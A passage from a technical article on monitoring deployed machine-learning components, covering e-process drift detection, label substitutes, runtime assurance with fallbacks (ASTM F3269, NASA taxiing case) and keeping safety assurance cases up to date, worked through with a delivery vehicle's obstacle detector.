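One solution is to start a new test at every encounter and add up all the products. Because a test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, the guarantee then concerns the average time until that happens. An alarm threshold of 100,000 guarantees an average of at least 100,000 encounters before the first false alarm, or about 20 months of driving. A rise in the failure rate to 2% takes about 1,700 encounters to detect, however long the detector has been running. For a vehicle that stays in service for years, this is probably a better choice than a single test that becomes less and less responsive.

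### Shifts of unknown form

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average since deployment. After each result, they multiply the evidence by

1 + λ(z − r)

where z is the observed loss, r is the permitted risk and λ is the size of the bet. The likelihood-ratio product for missed obstacles is the same formula with λ fixed at 1.61. Timans and colleagues instead recalculate λ from past results. They bet more when the average loss is further above r and when the losses vary less, so the operator does not have to guess the new failure rate in advance.

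The experiments covered three kinds of change. An image classifier received a growing share of pictures from outside its training categories, a model for satellite images trained on 11 years of data received images from the following five, and a model of a naval gas turbine received data reflecting increasing wear. Comparing the average observed loss with the limit gave too many false alarms. The methods based on e-processes stayed within their false-alarm limit, and those with adaptive bets had the shortest detection delays among them. Both the permitted risk and the false-alarm probability were 10%, so the experiments do not show how well the method would detect a rise in risk from 0.5% to 1%.

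Timans and colleagues also show that later changes can take longer to detect, because the new evidence has to outweigh the old. They shorten the delay by using a sliding window of recent results, but acknowledge that a short window increases the chance of false alarms.

The method can monitor many settings of a system at once, such as different alarm thresholds for a runtime monitor. It runs one e-process per setting and drops any setting whose risk appears too high. If no settings remain, the model itself needs attention. The guarantee applies to each individual setting over time, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever remaining setting looks best.

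### Separating a change of level from a change of ranking

An alarm about the overall rate does not identify the cause. Xu addresses this for models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers repay early, and the model predicts too few. But it may still be right about which borrowers are most likely to do so.

Xu separates the two by treating the month's number of early repayments, m, as given. The test then asks how probable it was that these particular m loans were the ones repaid. For a set of m loans, that probability is proportional to

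exp(β × sum of the loans' scores)

where β measures how strongly the scores relate to early repayment. The general level of repayments cancels out. Multiplying monthly likelihood ratios for β gives an e-process, and an alarm at 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

Xu applied this to mortgages from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, sampling 20,000 loans a month from January 2016 to August 2025. A separate monitor for the level raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one unchanged since 2015. The monitor for β raised no alarm for either model. This suggests correcting the predicted level before replacing the model.

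The lack of an alarm for β is weak evidence that the ranking was stable. A more sensitive rule, which looks for any change in β, signalled a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018. In simulations, a related restarted test took a median of 45 months to detect a large fall in β. A more conventional chart took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had shifted substantially.

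The operator can test the obstacle detector's failure rate separately for day and night, and count how much driving happens in each. Together, these checks help distinguish a change in either failure rate from a change in the mix of day and night driving. If only the mix has changed, the operator can restrict night driving without modifying the detector.

### Working with few labels

Reviewing every encounter is expensive. If the operator labels one encounter in 20, the 670 labels needed to detect a rise to 2% take 13,400 encounters, or 12 weeks. The operator must choose these encounters at random, whether or not anything seemed to go wrong. The test remains valid if the operator reviews a larger share as evidence builds up, as long as the sampling rate depends only on past results. Li used this approach with an expensive AI judge and detected declines on a single topic for a fifth to a third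 of the cost of having the judge grade everything. For the faintest declines, the approach did no better than a fixed sampling rate with the same budget.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds cheap automatic labels to the few correct ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

risk = average automatic loss on unlabelled cases + average of (true loss − automatic loss) on labelled cases

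Suppose the error rate estimated from automatic labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 9% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 10%. The automatic estimate is 1 percentage point too low on the labelled cases, so the method adds 1 point to the 12% and gets a corrected estimate of 13%. If the labelled cases are representative, poor automatic labels make this estimate noisier but don't bias it. The method then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to the corrected estimates.

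The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. For an image classifier under increasing noise, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using the correct labels alone. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed its limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the correct labels alone. More accurate automatic labels brought the average alarm forward, from step 509 with the weakest labelling model to step 450 with the strongest. The gains were useful but modest, and the tests allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%.

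The gain may be smaller still when failures are rare. With the best weighting of the automatic labels, and 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction of about 0.94ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the true and automatic losses. Suppose a second sensor catches 80% of the obstacle detector's misses and wrongly reports a miss in 1% of other encounters. At a failure rate of 0.5%, most of the sensor's reports are false, so ρ is only 0.48 and the variance falls by about 21%.

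An AI judge that supplies the labels can change too. A provider may update the model behind it without notice, and if the new model grades more strictly, the monitored system appears to get worse. Li keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items and has the current judge regrade them at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system cannot affect these grades, so a second e-process on the gap between judge and human labels detects only changes in the judge.

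If both e-processes raise an alarm at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the alarms to the judge. It correctly identified an unannounced model update in all 60 runs and a stricter grading instruction in 110 of 120. But the rule could miss a real decline that coincided with a change in the judge, so the operator would need to retest the system with a judge known to be sound.

### Late and missing labels

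*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that in 19 of them no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or complaints. In five of the 36, the evaluation itself was at fault. None of those five set off an alert, and the median time to discovery was 720 hours.

The labelling delay can easily be longer than the statistical delay. If the operator learns of misses 60 days late, the vehicle has another 9,600 encounters after a change before the first label reflecting it arrives. At a failure rate of 2%, the vehicle misses about 190 of these. The e-process then needs only about four days' worth of labels to raise the alarm.

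Late labels do not invalidate the test if they eventually arrive for every sampled encounter, but they can distort it in the meantime if the delay depends on the outcome. If collisions reach the operator at once and uneventful encounters wait for a monthly review, the early labels contain too many misses and can cause a false alarm. The operator can avoid this by waiting until the labels for a period are complete.

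Missing labels are more dangerous if the operator counts them as successes. If half of all failures go unreported, a true failure rate of 1.5% appears as 0.75%, which is below the certified bound. The e-process would then probably never raise an alarm, even though the true rate is almost double the bound.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time before labels arrive the blind period and examines seven kinds of substitute evidence. An experiment on 590,540 online transactions, some fraudulent, tested three of these kinds: changes in the inputs, changes in the model's scores, and the model's uncertainty. Together they detected every shift that involved the inputs but missed a shift in which the outcomes changed and the inputs did not.

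The successes are weak evidence, because Solozobov created the input shifts by adding noise to features that the monitors tracked. The missed shift matters more in practice, since fraudsters have a strong incentive to make their transactions look ordinary.

### Estimating the failure rate from alarms

The monitor's alarms also contain information about the failure rate, and they arrive immediately. The correction that gave the share of unfamiliar inputs, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also gives the detector's failure rate p from the monitor's detection rate c and false-alarm rate f:

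p = (alarm rate − f) / (c − f)

For a monitor that catches 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm rate of 6.5% implies a failure rate of (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 2%. At the original failure rate of 0.5%, the alarm rate would be 5.4%. A fourfold rise in failures adds only about one percentage point to the alarm rate.

An e-process on the alarm rate would take about 6,000 encounters to detect the rise to 2%. This is nine times as many as needed when the operator labels every encounter, but fewer than half of the 13,400 needed when the operator labels one in 20.

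This speed depends on c and f staying constant. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, perhaps because the weather changes, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.8% even though the detector has not changed. Underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous, and a shift that makes the detector worse may well make the monitor worse too. If the failure rate has risen to 2% but the monitor now catches only 40% of failures, the estimate is 0.9%.

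Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues extend their running estimate of accuracy to an estimate of risk. They use a moving window of recent alarms to split the inputs into branches according to whether a shift occurred, whether the monitor caught it and whether the network was correct, and they assign a cost to each branch. The running risk is the sum of each branch's probability times its cost.

A simplified version for the obstacle detector could assign a loss of 1,000 to a miss that the monitor doesn't catch and 1 to any stop. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the expected loss per encounter is 0.1% × 1,000 + 5.4% × 1, or about 1.05. At 2%, it is about 4.07. A short window reflects changes quickly but gives a noisy estimate. With 1,000 encounters, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is twice the original rate.

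### Monitoring models that adapt in use

Some models update themselves during operation using the new inputs, without labels. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule to such models, with the model's own uncertainty in place of labels. For right-or-wrong errors, their lower bound amounts to

error rate ≥ share of uncertain outputs − share that were uncertain but correct in calibration

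If 12% of outputs in calibration were uncertain but correct, and 30% of outputs are now uncertain, the model is wrong at least 30% − 12% = 18% of the time. This bound assumes that the share of outputs that are uncertain but correct has risen since calibration by no more than the current share that are confident but wrong. The monitor also subtracts a margin for chance from the bound.

Under severe image noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It correctly raised no alarm on ordinary images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also made a model adapt so fast that it collapsed and gave every image the same label. The monitor detected the collapse shortly afterwards, even though it relied on the failing model's outputs.

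The assumption held in nearly all the tests, but checking it requires the labels that the method is meant to do without. Under severe noise, the assumption failed persistently for a model that did not adapt. For methods that adapt only the last layer of a network, uncertainty was so unreliable that the alarm did not go off under severe shift, and Schirmer and colleagues had to use a different measure. When the obstacle detector misses an obstacle, there may also be no output whose uncertainty the operator could check.

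Every substitute for labels depends on an assumption that can fail without visible signs. The table covers Solozobov's seven kinds and the corrected alarm rate.

| Substitute for labels | What it assumes | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in inputs or in the model's scores | Harmful changes alter them | Outcomes change while inputs and scores look the same |
| The model's uncertainty | Uncertainty rises with errors | The model is confidently wrong |
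| Disagreement between models | Different models fail on different cases | All of them make the same error |
| Complaints, overrides and manual reviews | People notice errors and report them at a steady rate | Nobody notices, or reporting habits change |
| The labels that arrive first | They resemble the later ones | Difficult cases take longer to resolve |
| Automatic labels without correction | The labeller's errors stay the same | The labeller changes or shares the system's blind spots |
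| Corrected alarm rate | The monitor's error rates stay the same | The monitor catches fewer failures as failures increase |

Combining several substitutes helps only if they miss different kinds of change. If the outcomes change but the inputs and the model's outputs do not, no method that relies on inputs and outputs alone can detect the change. The operator therefore needs reliable labels for some randomly chosen encounters. For the delivery vehicle, labelling one encounter in 20 means eight reviews a day. Pooling reviews from ten similar vehicles would provide the 670 labels in just over a week.

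## Switching to a fallback when an alarm is raised

When a monitor raises an alarm during an encounter, another part of the system has to take control before the vehicle hits anything. The usual design for this is runtime assurance, in which a separately assured monitor watches a component that nobody can fully certify, and a switch hands control to a fallback when the monitor finds a problem. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the "simplex architecture" of the late 1990s, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a more capable one.

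The untrusted component can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft's path towards the ground was enough to trigger the system, so it did not have to detect why the pilot had stopped responding. The obstacle detector is harder to monitor, because a vehicle driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected has a normal speed and position until shortly before the collision. The monitor therefore has to check the detector itself or use another sensor.

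### The architecture in ASTM F3269

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out this design for aircraft, mainly drones. Its term for the untrusted component is the "complex function".

| Part | Task | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (the AI component) | Does the job in normal operation | No conventional assurance, but the standard warns against using the architecture to excuse a poor design |
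| Input manager | Checks data for the monitor and the fallback | Both receive only valid, consistent data |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that will lead out of the safe state | It detects this in time, with an acceptable false-alarm rate |
| Switch | Passes on one output | It obeys only the monitor, and exactly one source is in control at any time |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the system within safe limits | Its output is ready when the monitor selects it and keeps the system within those limits |

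According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If a failure of that job could be catastrophic, all three need the highest level. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) add that the fallback must work safely from any state in which the monitor might invoke it. They also insist that the developer must still assure the AI component.

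A high assurance level gives confidence that a monitor's software computes the score and applies the threshold as specified, but it does not make the monitor good at catching failures. The obstacle monitor could meet the most demanding software standard and still have a bound of 18% on its miss rate.

The developer must also work out where the protection applies. F3269 defines this coverage as

(conditions where some fallback works) ∩ (conditions where some monitor works)

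If the vehicle's monitor works by day and night but the developer has verified emergency braking only on dry roads, the coverage includes only dry roads. The operator must keep the vehicle within that coverage, so the permitted conditions can be narrower than the monitor's test results alone would allow.

The design lets developers update the complex function with fewer changes to the approval. This works well for a monitor that watches only the aircraft's path, but less well for the obstacle monitor, whose threshold depends on how one version of the detector fails. A new version may fail on different inputs, and the developer would then have to recalibrate the monitor.

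### How much time the switch needs

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe because it cannot stop in time. F3269 therefore uses an outer limit that the system must never cross and an inner limit at which the monitor acts. The gap between them has to allow for detecting the problem, selecting and starting the fallback, switching to it and completing the recovery.

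The standard sets no general number of seconds, because the time depends on the system. For a braking vehicle, the distance needed is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the delivery vehicle starts braking half a second after the camera captures an image, then slows by 4 metres per second every second. It needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 31 metres from 50 km/h. An alarm raised when the pedestrian is 20 metres away is early enough at 30 km/h but too late at 50 km/h. If late alarms count as misses, the monitor's miss rate therefore depends on the vehicle's speed, even if its scores do not.

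*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reduces the delay by planning the escape in advance. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, and this version accepts a plan only if a feasible fallback exists alongside it. In a simulated landing, a small drone that planned this way could abort and fly into open space when its perception failed. A comparison controller, which tried to compute an escape only after the fault, was unsafe. The drone simulations used a perfect monitor, so they support the planning method but do not test fault detection.

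### NASA's centreline-tracking case

Researchers at NASA and their colleagues worked through each step from test results to switching rules for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A camera on the wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. All the tests used the X-Plane flight simulator.

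The first step was to find out where the network works. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so trying every combination of ten values for each of five variables would have taken 208 days. SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) instead uses active learning. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, picks the next run that should improve the model most, and repeats. It concentrates on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where runs are most informative.

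He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and recorded its greatest distance from the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. Runs that started to the left of the centreline went better than those that started to the right. With the 40-foot limit, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because earlier images were too dark and later ones showed the aircraft's own shadow, which was absent from the network's training data.

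The researchers also placed a black square on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square did little harm in most positions, but it could make the system fail when it was near the horizon or the front wheel. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2023) compared two networks on this test. The first was better overall, but the second was less sensitive to dirt.

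The second step was to turn these boundaries into conditions that R2U2, a monitoring program, can check during taxiing. R2U2 uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about how long or in what order things happen. He and Schumann's extended version (2024) lists 28 conditions, including these:

- The starting position and heading lie inside the safe region that SYSAI mapped.
- The local time is between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m.
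- The aircraft does not stay near the right edge while pointing further right for more than 10 seconds.
- If dirt appears in a part of the image that is critical for the first network, the second takes over.

The monitor permits taxiing until 2:30 p.m., although the 2024 paper itself reports that performance drops after 2 p.m., and the 2022 paper put the end of satisfactory performance at about 1 p.m. Neither paper explains the later limit.

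If the active network violates a condition, R2U2 checks whether the other one meets the requirements. The switch selects that network if it does and the fallback if it doesn't. For the fallback, He et al. suggest dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

### The switching formula and its 10-second delay

The 2023 paper gives one switching rule in full. In plainer notation, the aircraft may switch to the second network if

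tracking is on
AND H[20 s] (second network inactive)
AND local time is after 11:00
AND H[10 s] (image fuzziness > threshold)

H[10 s] means that the condition has held continuously for the past 10 seconds, so a patch of mist that blurs the image for four seconds does not cause a switch. Without this delay, an image whose fuzziness hovered around the threshold could make the system change networks at every reading. The 20-second condition prevents a return to the second network just after the system has left it.

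He and Schumann say the 10-second delay is meant to avoid rapid switching, but they do not calculate whether it is short enough to be safe. The 2022 paper limits the taxiing speed to 5 metres per second, so the aircraft can roll 50 metres while the monitor waits. With a constant heading error of 10 degrees, it would drift nearly 9 metres sideways, or 28 of the permitted 40 feet. That may be tolerable for a slow aircraft that starts near the centreline. A delivery vehicle at 50 km/h would cover 139 metres in the same time, so its monitor could not wait that long before braking.

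The simulations showed that the two networks have different weaknesses and that SYSAI can map these well enough to base switching rules on them. But the three papers report no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the monitor, no comparison of runs with and without switching, and no test of the fallback. The researchers ran no trials on a real aircraft and left the problem of harmful jolts during switching to future work. The case is therefore good evidence that test results can supply the conditions for a monitor, but it shows very little about how much the monitor reduces risk.

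### Adding up the risk of the whole system

A system with a fallback can fail in three ways:

system failure rate ≤ undetected failures + failures detected too late + failures of the fallback

For the obstacle detector, the test results support a bound on the first term. The detector fails in at most 0.77% of encounters, and the monitor misses at most 18% of those failures when its threshold is the lowest of the 15 calibration scores. Multiplying these bounds gives an undetected failure in at most about 0.14% of encounters. At 20 encounters an hour, that could mean one undetected failure every 36 hours.

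Each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, so each has at most a 5% chance of being too low. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is too low is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, which leaves at least 90% confidence in the product. This holds even if errors in the two bounds are related, as they may be here because both bounds come from the same 15 failures. For 95% confidence in the product, the developer can compute each bound at 97.5%, which raises the bounds to 0.82% and 22% and their product to 0.18%.

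Testing the detector and monitor together could give a tighter bound, as with the camera and radar. If 3,000 new encounters at a fixed threshold produced no undetected failure, the 95% bound would again be 0.10%. One undetected failure would raise it to 0.16%. The developer cannot reuse the original 3,000 encounters for this test, because it chose the threshold so that all 15 failures among them would raise an alarm.

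The other two terms have to be measured separately. Suppose the alarm comes too late for 10% of the detector's failures, and one emergency stop in 1,000 goes wrong, for example because another vehicle hits this one from behind. At this threshold the false-alarm rate is 30%, so the fallback takes over in about 30% of encounters.

| Source of failure | Calculation | Share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
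| Undetected | 0.77% × 18% | 0.14% |
| Detected too late | 0.77% × 10% | 0.08% |
| Fallback fails | 30% × 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Total | | 0.25% |

The last two rows rest on invented figures, so the 90% confidence does not apply to the total. If the developer replaced the three new inputs (the late share, the alarm rate and the fallback's failure rate) with 95% bounds, the total would depend on five bounds, and the union bound would guarantee only 75% confidence. The developer can shorten the sum by counting a late alarm as a miss during calibration, as Feldman and colleagues did for their flight-test monitor. If all 15 alarms came early enough, the 18% bound would cover both missed and late alarms.

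Almost all the stops in this example follow false alarms, so nearly all of the fallback's failures do too. In 10,000 encounters, the monitor would raise about 3,030 alarms, of which 47 are real. If more than 47 of the stops went wrong, the fallback would cause more failures than the monitor prevented. In general, the fallback's failure rate has to be lower than the share of alarms that are real, which is 1.5% here, assuming that a failed stop is as harmful as a missed obstacle. This calculation leaves out false alarms on clear road, which make the requirement stricter.

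*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three quantities: the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. Dario and colleagues measured these for the runway detector's monitors, in pairs and all three together. In every 1,000 ordinary images, the network made 202 errors. The monitors for operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs together stopped about 74 of these errors but also rejected 275 correct results. About 21% of the rejections were therefore justified, so a fallback that failed more than a fifth of the time would cancel the benefit.

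Brat and Pai suggest that more false alarms may be acceptable from a more safety-critical monitor. That is reasonable when the fallback is very safe, as stopping may be for a slow vehicle on a quiet street. It is less reasonable on a motorway, where each unnecessary stop creates a danger.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

The multiplication above is valid because the 18% miss rate applies to the detector's actual failures. A miss rate measured on other cases would be wrong to use here, since the monitor may do worst on the same inputs as the detector.

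Suppose the monitor misses 2% of failures by day and 12.5% at night. A tester who inserts artificial faults into randomly chosen encounters, a tenth of them at night, would measure a miss rate of about 3%. Multiplying this by the detector's average failure rate of 0.5% gives 0.015% undetected failures. The correct calculation multiplies the rates within each condition first:

0.9 × 0.33% × 2% + 0.1 × 2.0% × 12.5% = 0.031%

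The true figure is twice as high, because darkness makes both the detector and the monitor worse. If half of the encounters are at night, the true figure rises to 0.13%. Splitting the data into day and night removes only the part of the problem that darkness explains. Among the night encounters, pedestrians in dark clothing may cause both systems to fail, and the day and night rates would not reveal this.

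Shared failures often have a technical cause. A dirty lens affects both the network and a monitor that uses the same camera. A monitor that relies on the network's confidence can also miss errors because, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) explains, networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence. The NASA monitor also depends partly on the network it checks. Its rule about drifting towards the edge uses the network's estimates of position and heading, so the rule raises no alarm if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline. He and Schumann add a navigation signal such as GPS as a cross-check, though they do not treat it as verified.

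Safety standards try to prevent this by requiring the monitor and the learned component to be independent. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) interprets IEC 61508 as requiring developers to look for and remove common causes of failure and failures that spread from one part to the other. The learned component can then count as non-safety-related, while the monitor takes on its safety requirements. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that if the monitor and the AI component share data-preparation software, that software needs the monitor's assurance level too.

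Using several copies of the AI component is a weaker remedy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, analyses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centreline after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight computer announces a failure when all three outputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. But all three cameras view the same runway in the same light. The model in the report had a squared error of 15.7 at night, against 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions, even though its training data included night images. If darkness pushed all three networks towards the same wrong answer, their outputs would agree and the computer would not raise an alarm.

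A fully independent monitor that is simple enough to verify may perform poorly at the task. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call this limited performance a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which runtime assurance normally forbids, and derive conditions under which this preserves safety. Such a proof would show whether the design is sound, but the developer of the obstacle detector would still have to measure how often the monitor and the learned component fail together.

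### Repeated switching

If the AI component regains control as soon as the alarm clears, the system may switch back and forth. F3269 calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it. Each switch can jolt the vehicle, and the controller that takes over may start from an outdated estimate of speed or position.

A common remedy is to use one threshold for raising the alarm and a stricter one for clearing it, as He and colleagues do for the taxiing aircraft's heading. They count the heading error as large once it exceeds 10 degrees and until it falls to 8 degrees or less. In the 2024 version, R2U2 also monitors its own behaviour, with a rule that limits how often the system may switch back and forth between components.

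A delay is safer before returning control to the detector than before switching to the fallback. If the vehicle waits 10 seconds before returning control, it loses some time, but waiting 10 seconds before braking could cause a collision. A delay before switching is acceptable under the NASA rule because the rule chooses between two networks that can both steer in many conditions. After an obstacle alarm, the vehicle should brake immediately and wait longer before moving off again.

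Another solution is never to switch back. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies recovery controllers that stay in control until the aircraft's operation ends, ideally with a safe stop. This prevents chattering, but every false alarm ends the mission. At 20 encounters an hour, a 30% false-alarm rate would give the delivery vehicle about six false alarms an hour, so it could hardly finish a delivery. Repeated alarms may also justify reassessing the certificate.

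### When there is no safe place to stop

Stopping is a good fallback for a delivery vehicle on a quiet street but a bad one on a level crossing. An aircraft that has just touched down takes time to stop and must be able to steer until it does. Paul and colleagues classify the loss of steering data from all three channels as catastrophic, because the aircraft may be unable to land safely without that data. An alarm that the networks disagree helps only if a pilot or another system can then steer, and in their more autonomous scenario there is no human to take over.

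Such a system needs a fallback that can continue the task, perhaps less well. For the landing aircraft, this could be a separate guidance system that does not depend on cameras. The developer has to show that this guidance system works from any position in which the networks might fail, which is much harder than showing that the brakes work.

The alternative is for the vehicle to avoid states it cannot escape. The planning method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* does this in a simulation where a vehicle crosses a road. The vehicle slows down and keeps an escape route to the safe area on its own side, and it commits to the far side only once it has found a feasible path across. The delivery vehicle could follow the same rule at a level crossing by waiting until the road beyond is clear. If an alarm were then raised while it was on the tracks, it would drive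 on to a space it had already checked, though that check would depend on sensors that can miss an obstacle.

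## Keeping the safety argument up to date

The vehicle makes a record each time the fallback takes over. One record rarely changes anything, but a series can contradict an assumption behind the certificate. The assurance case should state which measurement bears on which assumption, because otherwise the operator will not notice the contradiction.

### Attaching monitors to assumptions

An assurance case is structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for instance that the delivery vehicle seldom hits an obstacle in its permitted conditions. The claims below it are narrower and together support it: the detector misses at most 0.77% of obstacles, the monitor misses at most 18% of the detector's failures, and the vehicle can brake in time. Test results support each narrower claim only under certain assumptions, such as that about a tenth of encounters happen at night. Developers often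 draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols for such arguments.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in the safety argument. An indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a value beyond the threshold is evidence against the claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) observes that developers often leave it unclear how an indicator contributes to safety. For the obstacle detector, a table could make this connection explicit.

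| Assumption | Test evidence | Runtime measure | Threshold | Who receives the alert | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of encounters are at night | 300 of 3,000 test encounters | Weekly count, using a clock | Above 10% | Operator | Restrict night driving |
| The detector misses at most 0.77% of obstacles | 15 misses in 3,000 | E-process on randomly reviewed encounters | Product reaches 100 | Operator and authority | Restrict or suspend |
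| The monitor misses at most 18% of the detector's failures | Alarms for all 15 calibration failures | E-process on the failures that reviewers find | Product reaches 100 | Operator and developer | Suspend, then recalibrate |
| Alarms leave enough room to brake | Stopping distance of 13 metres from 30 km/h | Distance to the obstacle at each real alarm | Below 13 metres | Operator and developer | Lower the speed limit |
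| The vehicle matches the tested version | Version list in the certificate | Comparison at every start | Any difference | Developer and authority | Keep the vehicle parked until assessed |

The version check gives an answer at once and the night count within a week, but the check on the monitor takes much longer. With eight reviewed encounters a day and a failure rate of 0.5%, reviewers find one of the detector's failures about every 25 days. If the monitor began to miss half of these failures, an e-process designed for that change would need about 18 detector failures to detect it. This would take 15 months for one vehicle, or about six weeks for a fleet of ten.

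The indicators can also stop working. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators still perform as expected. The vehicle's operator could add recordings that contain known misses to the reviewers' work and count how many of those misses the reviewers find.

### How much confidence to lose after a violation

According to *CUBICS*, runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint holds, which leaves open how far confidence in the claim should fall. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule for this and try it on a simulated detector of traffic cones. They describe confidence in a claim with three numbers that add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, these are

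belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues then add uncertainty because the quality of the test data is in doubt.

In operation, the monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation of the claim if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range. The rule first adds the new counts to the old ones, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. One violation in ten frames gives a disbelief of 1/12 for that window. If the rule moves the same fraction of belief, then ignoring the added uncertainty, belief in the claim falls from 0.956 to about 0.876. Adding the counts alone would hardly change it, because one violation is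 very few compared with 2,440 test results.

A strong reaction to violations is reasonable for a safety indicator, but unlike an e-process, the resulting number has no guaranteed error rate. The threshold is a bigger weakness, because a frame in which the detector misses 40% of the cones still counts in favour of the claim, although the detector missed only 4% in testing. A frame with no cones also counts in favour, so a long drive on an empty road increases confidence in the detector even though there was nothing to detect. The rule also needs the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road.

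Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest raising the uncertainty when no fresh evidence arrives, so that old results gradually count for less. They leave the details to future work.

### What software can update automatically

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-phase framework that updates the whole safety argument.

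1. At design time, engineers build formal models of the system, check them with software and turn the results into a GSN argument. They tag claims with the monitor that watches them, the lowest acceptable confidence and the cost of replacing the evidence.
2. At runtime, a claim reopens if a monitor detects a violated assumption or if confidence falls below the limit, for example 0.95. The relevant log goes with it.
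3. After a change, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They repeat the verification only for invalid and uncertain claims, in an order that depends on cost and on how critical each claim is to safety.

The case study is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. A safety controller slows the robot when the reading passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The researchers modelled this controller in RoboChart, a language for describing robots as state machines. A checker called FDR4 explored all 209 of the model's reachable states and confirmed that the controller always has a next step and behaves deterministically. A second tool, PRISM, calculates probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its patrol without entering a forbidden zone.

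When an engineer saves a file of properties, the researchers' plugin runs PRISM, reads the results and regenerates the GSN argument. Engineers still link the RoboChart results and insert the tags by hand. The runtime and post-change phases are future work, as is support for learned components. The case study shows that software can keep an argument consistent with its design models, but no runtime monitor has yet reopened a claim.

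Somebody also has to check that each formula matches its claim. One of the claims in the case study is that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into caution mode. The formula for it is

P ≥ 1 [ F (radiation = warning AND mode = caution) ]

This requires only that the two are certain to occur together at least once during the mission. A robot that ignored nine warnings and reacted to the tenth would satisfy it. A separate RoboChart check ties the robot's speed to each radiation reading, but the plugin would still copy the weaker result into the argument after every change.

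### Machine-readable requirements and expiry dates

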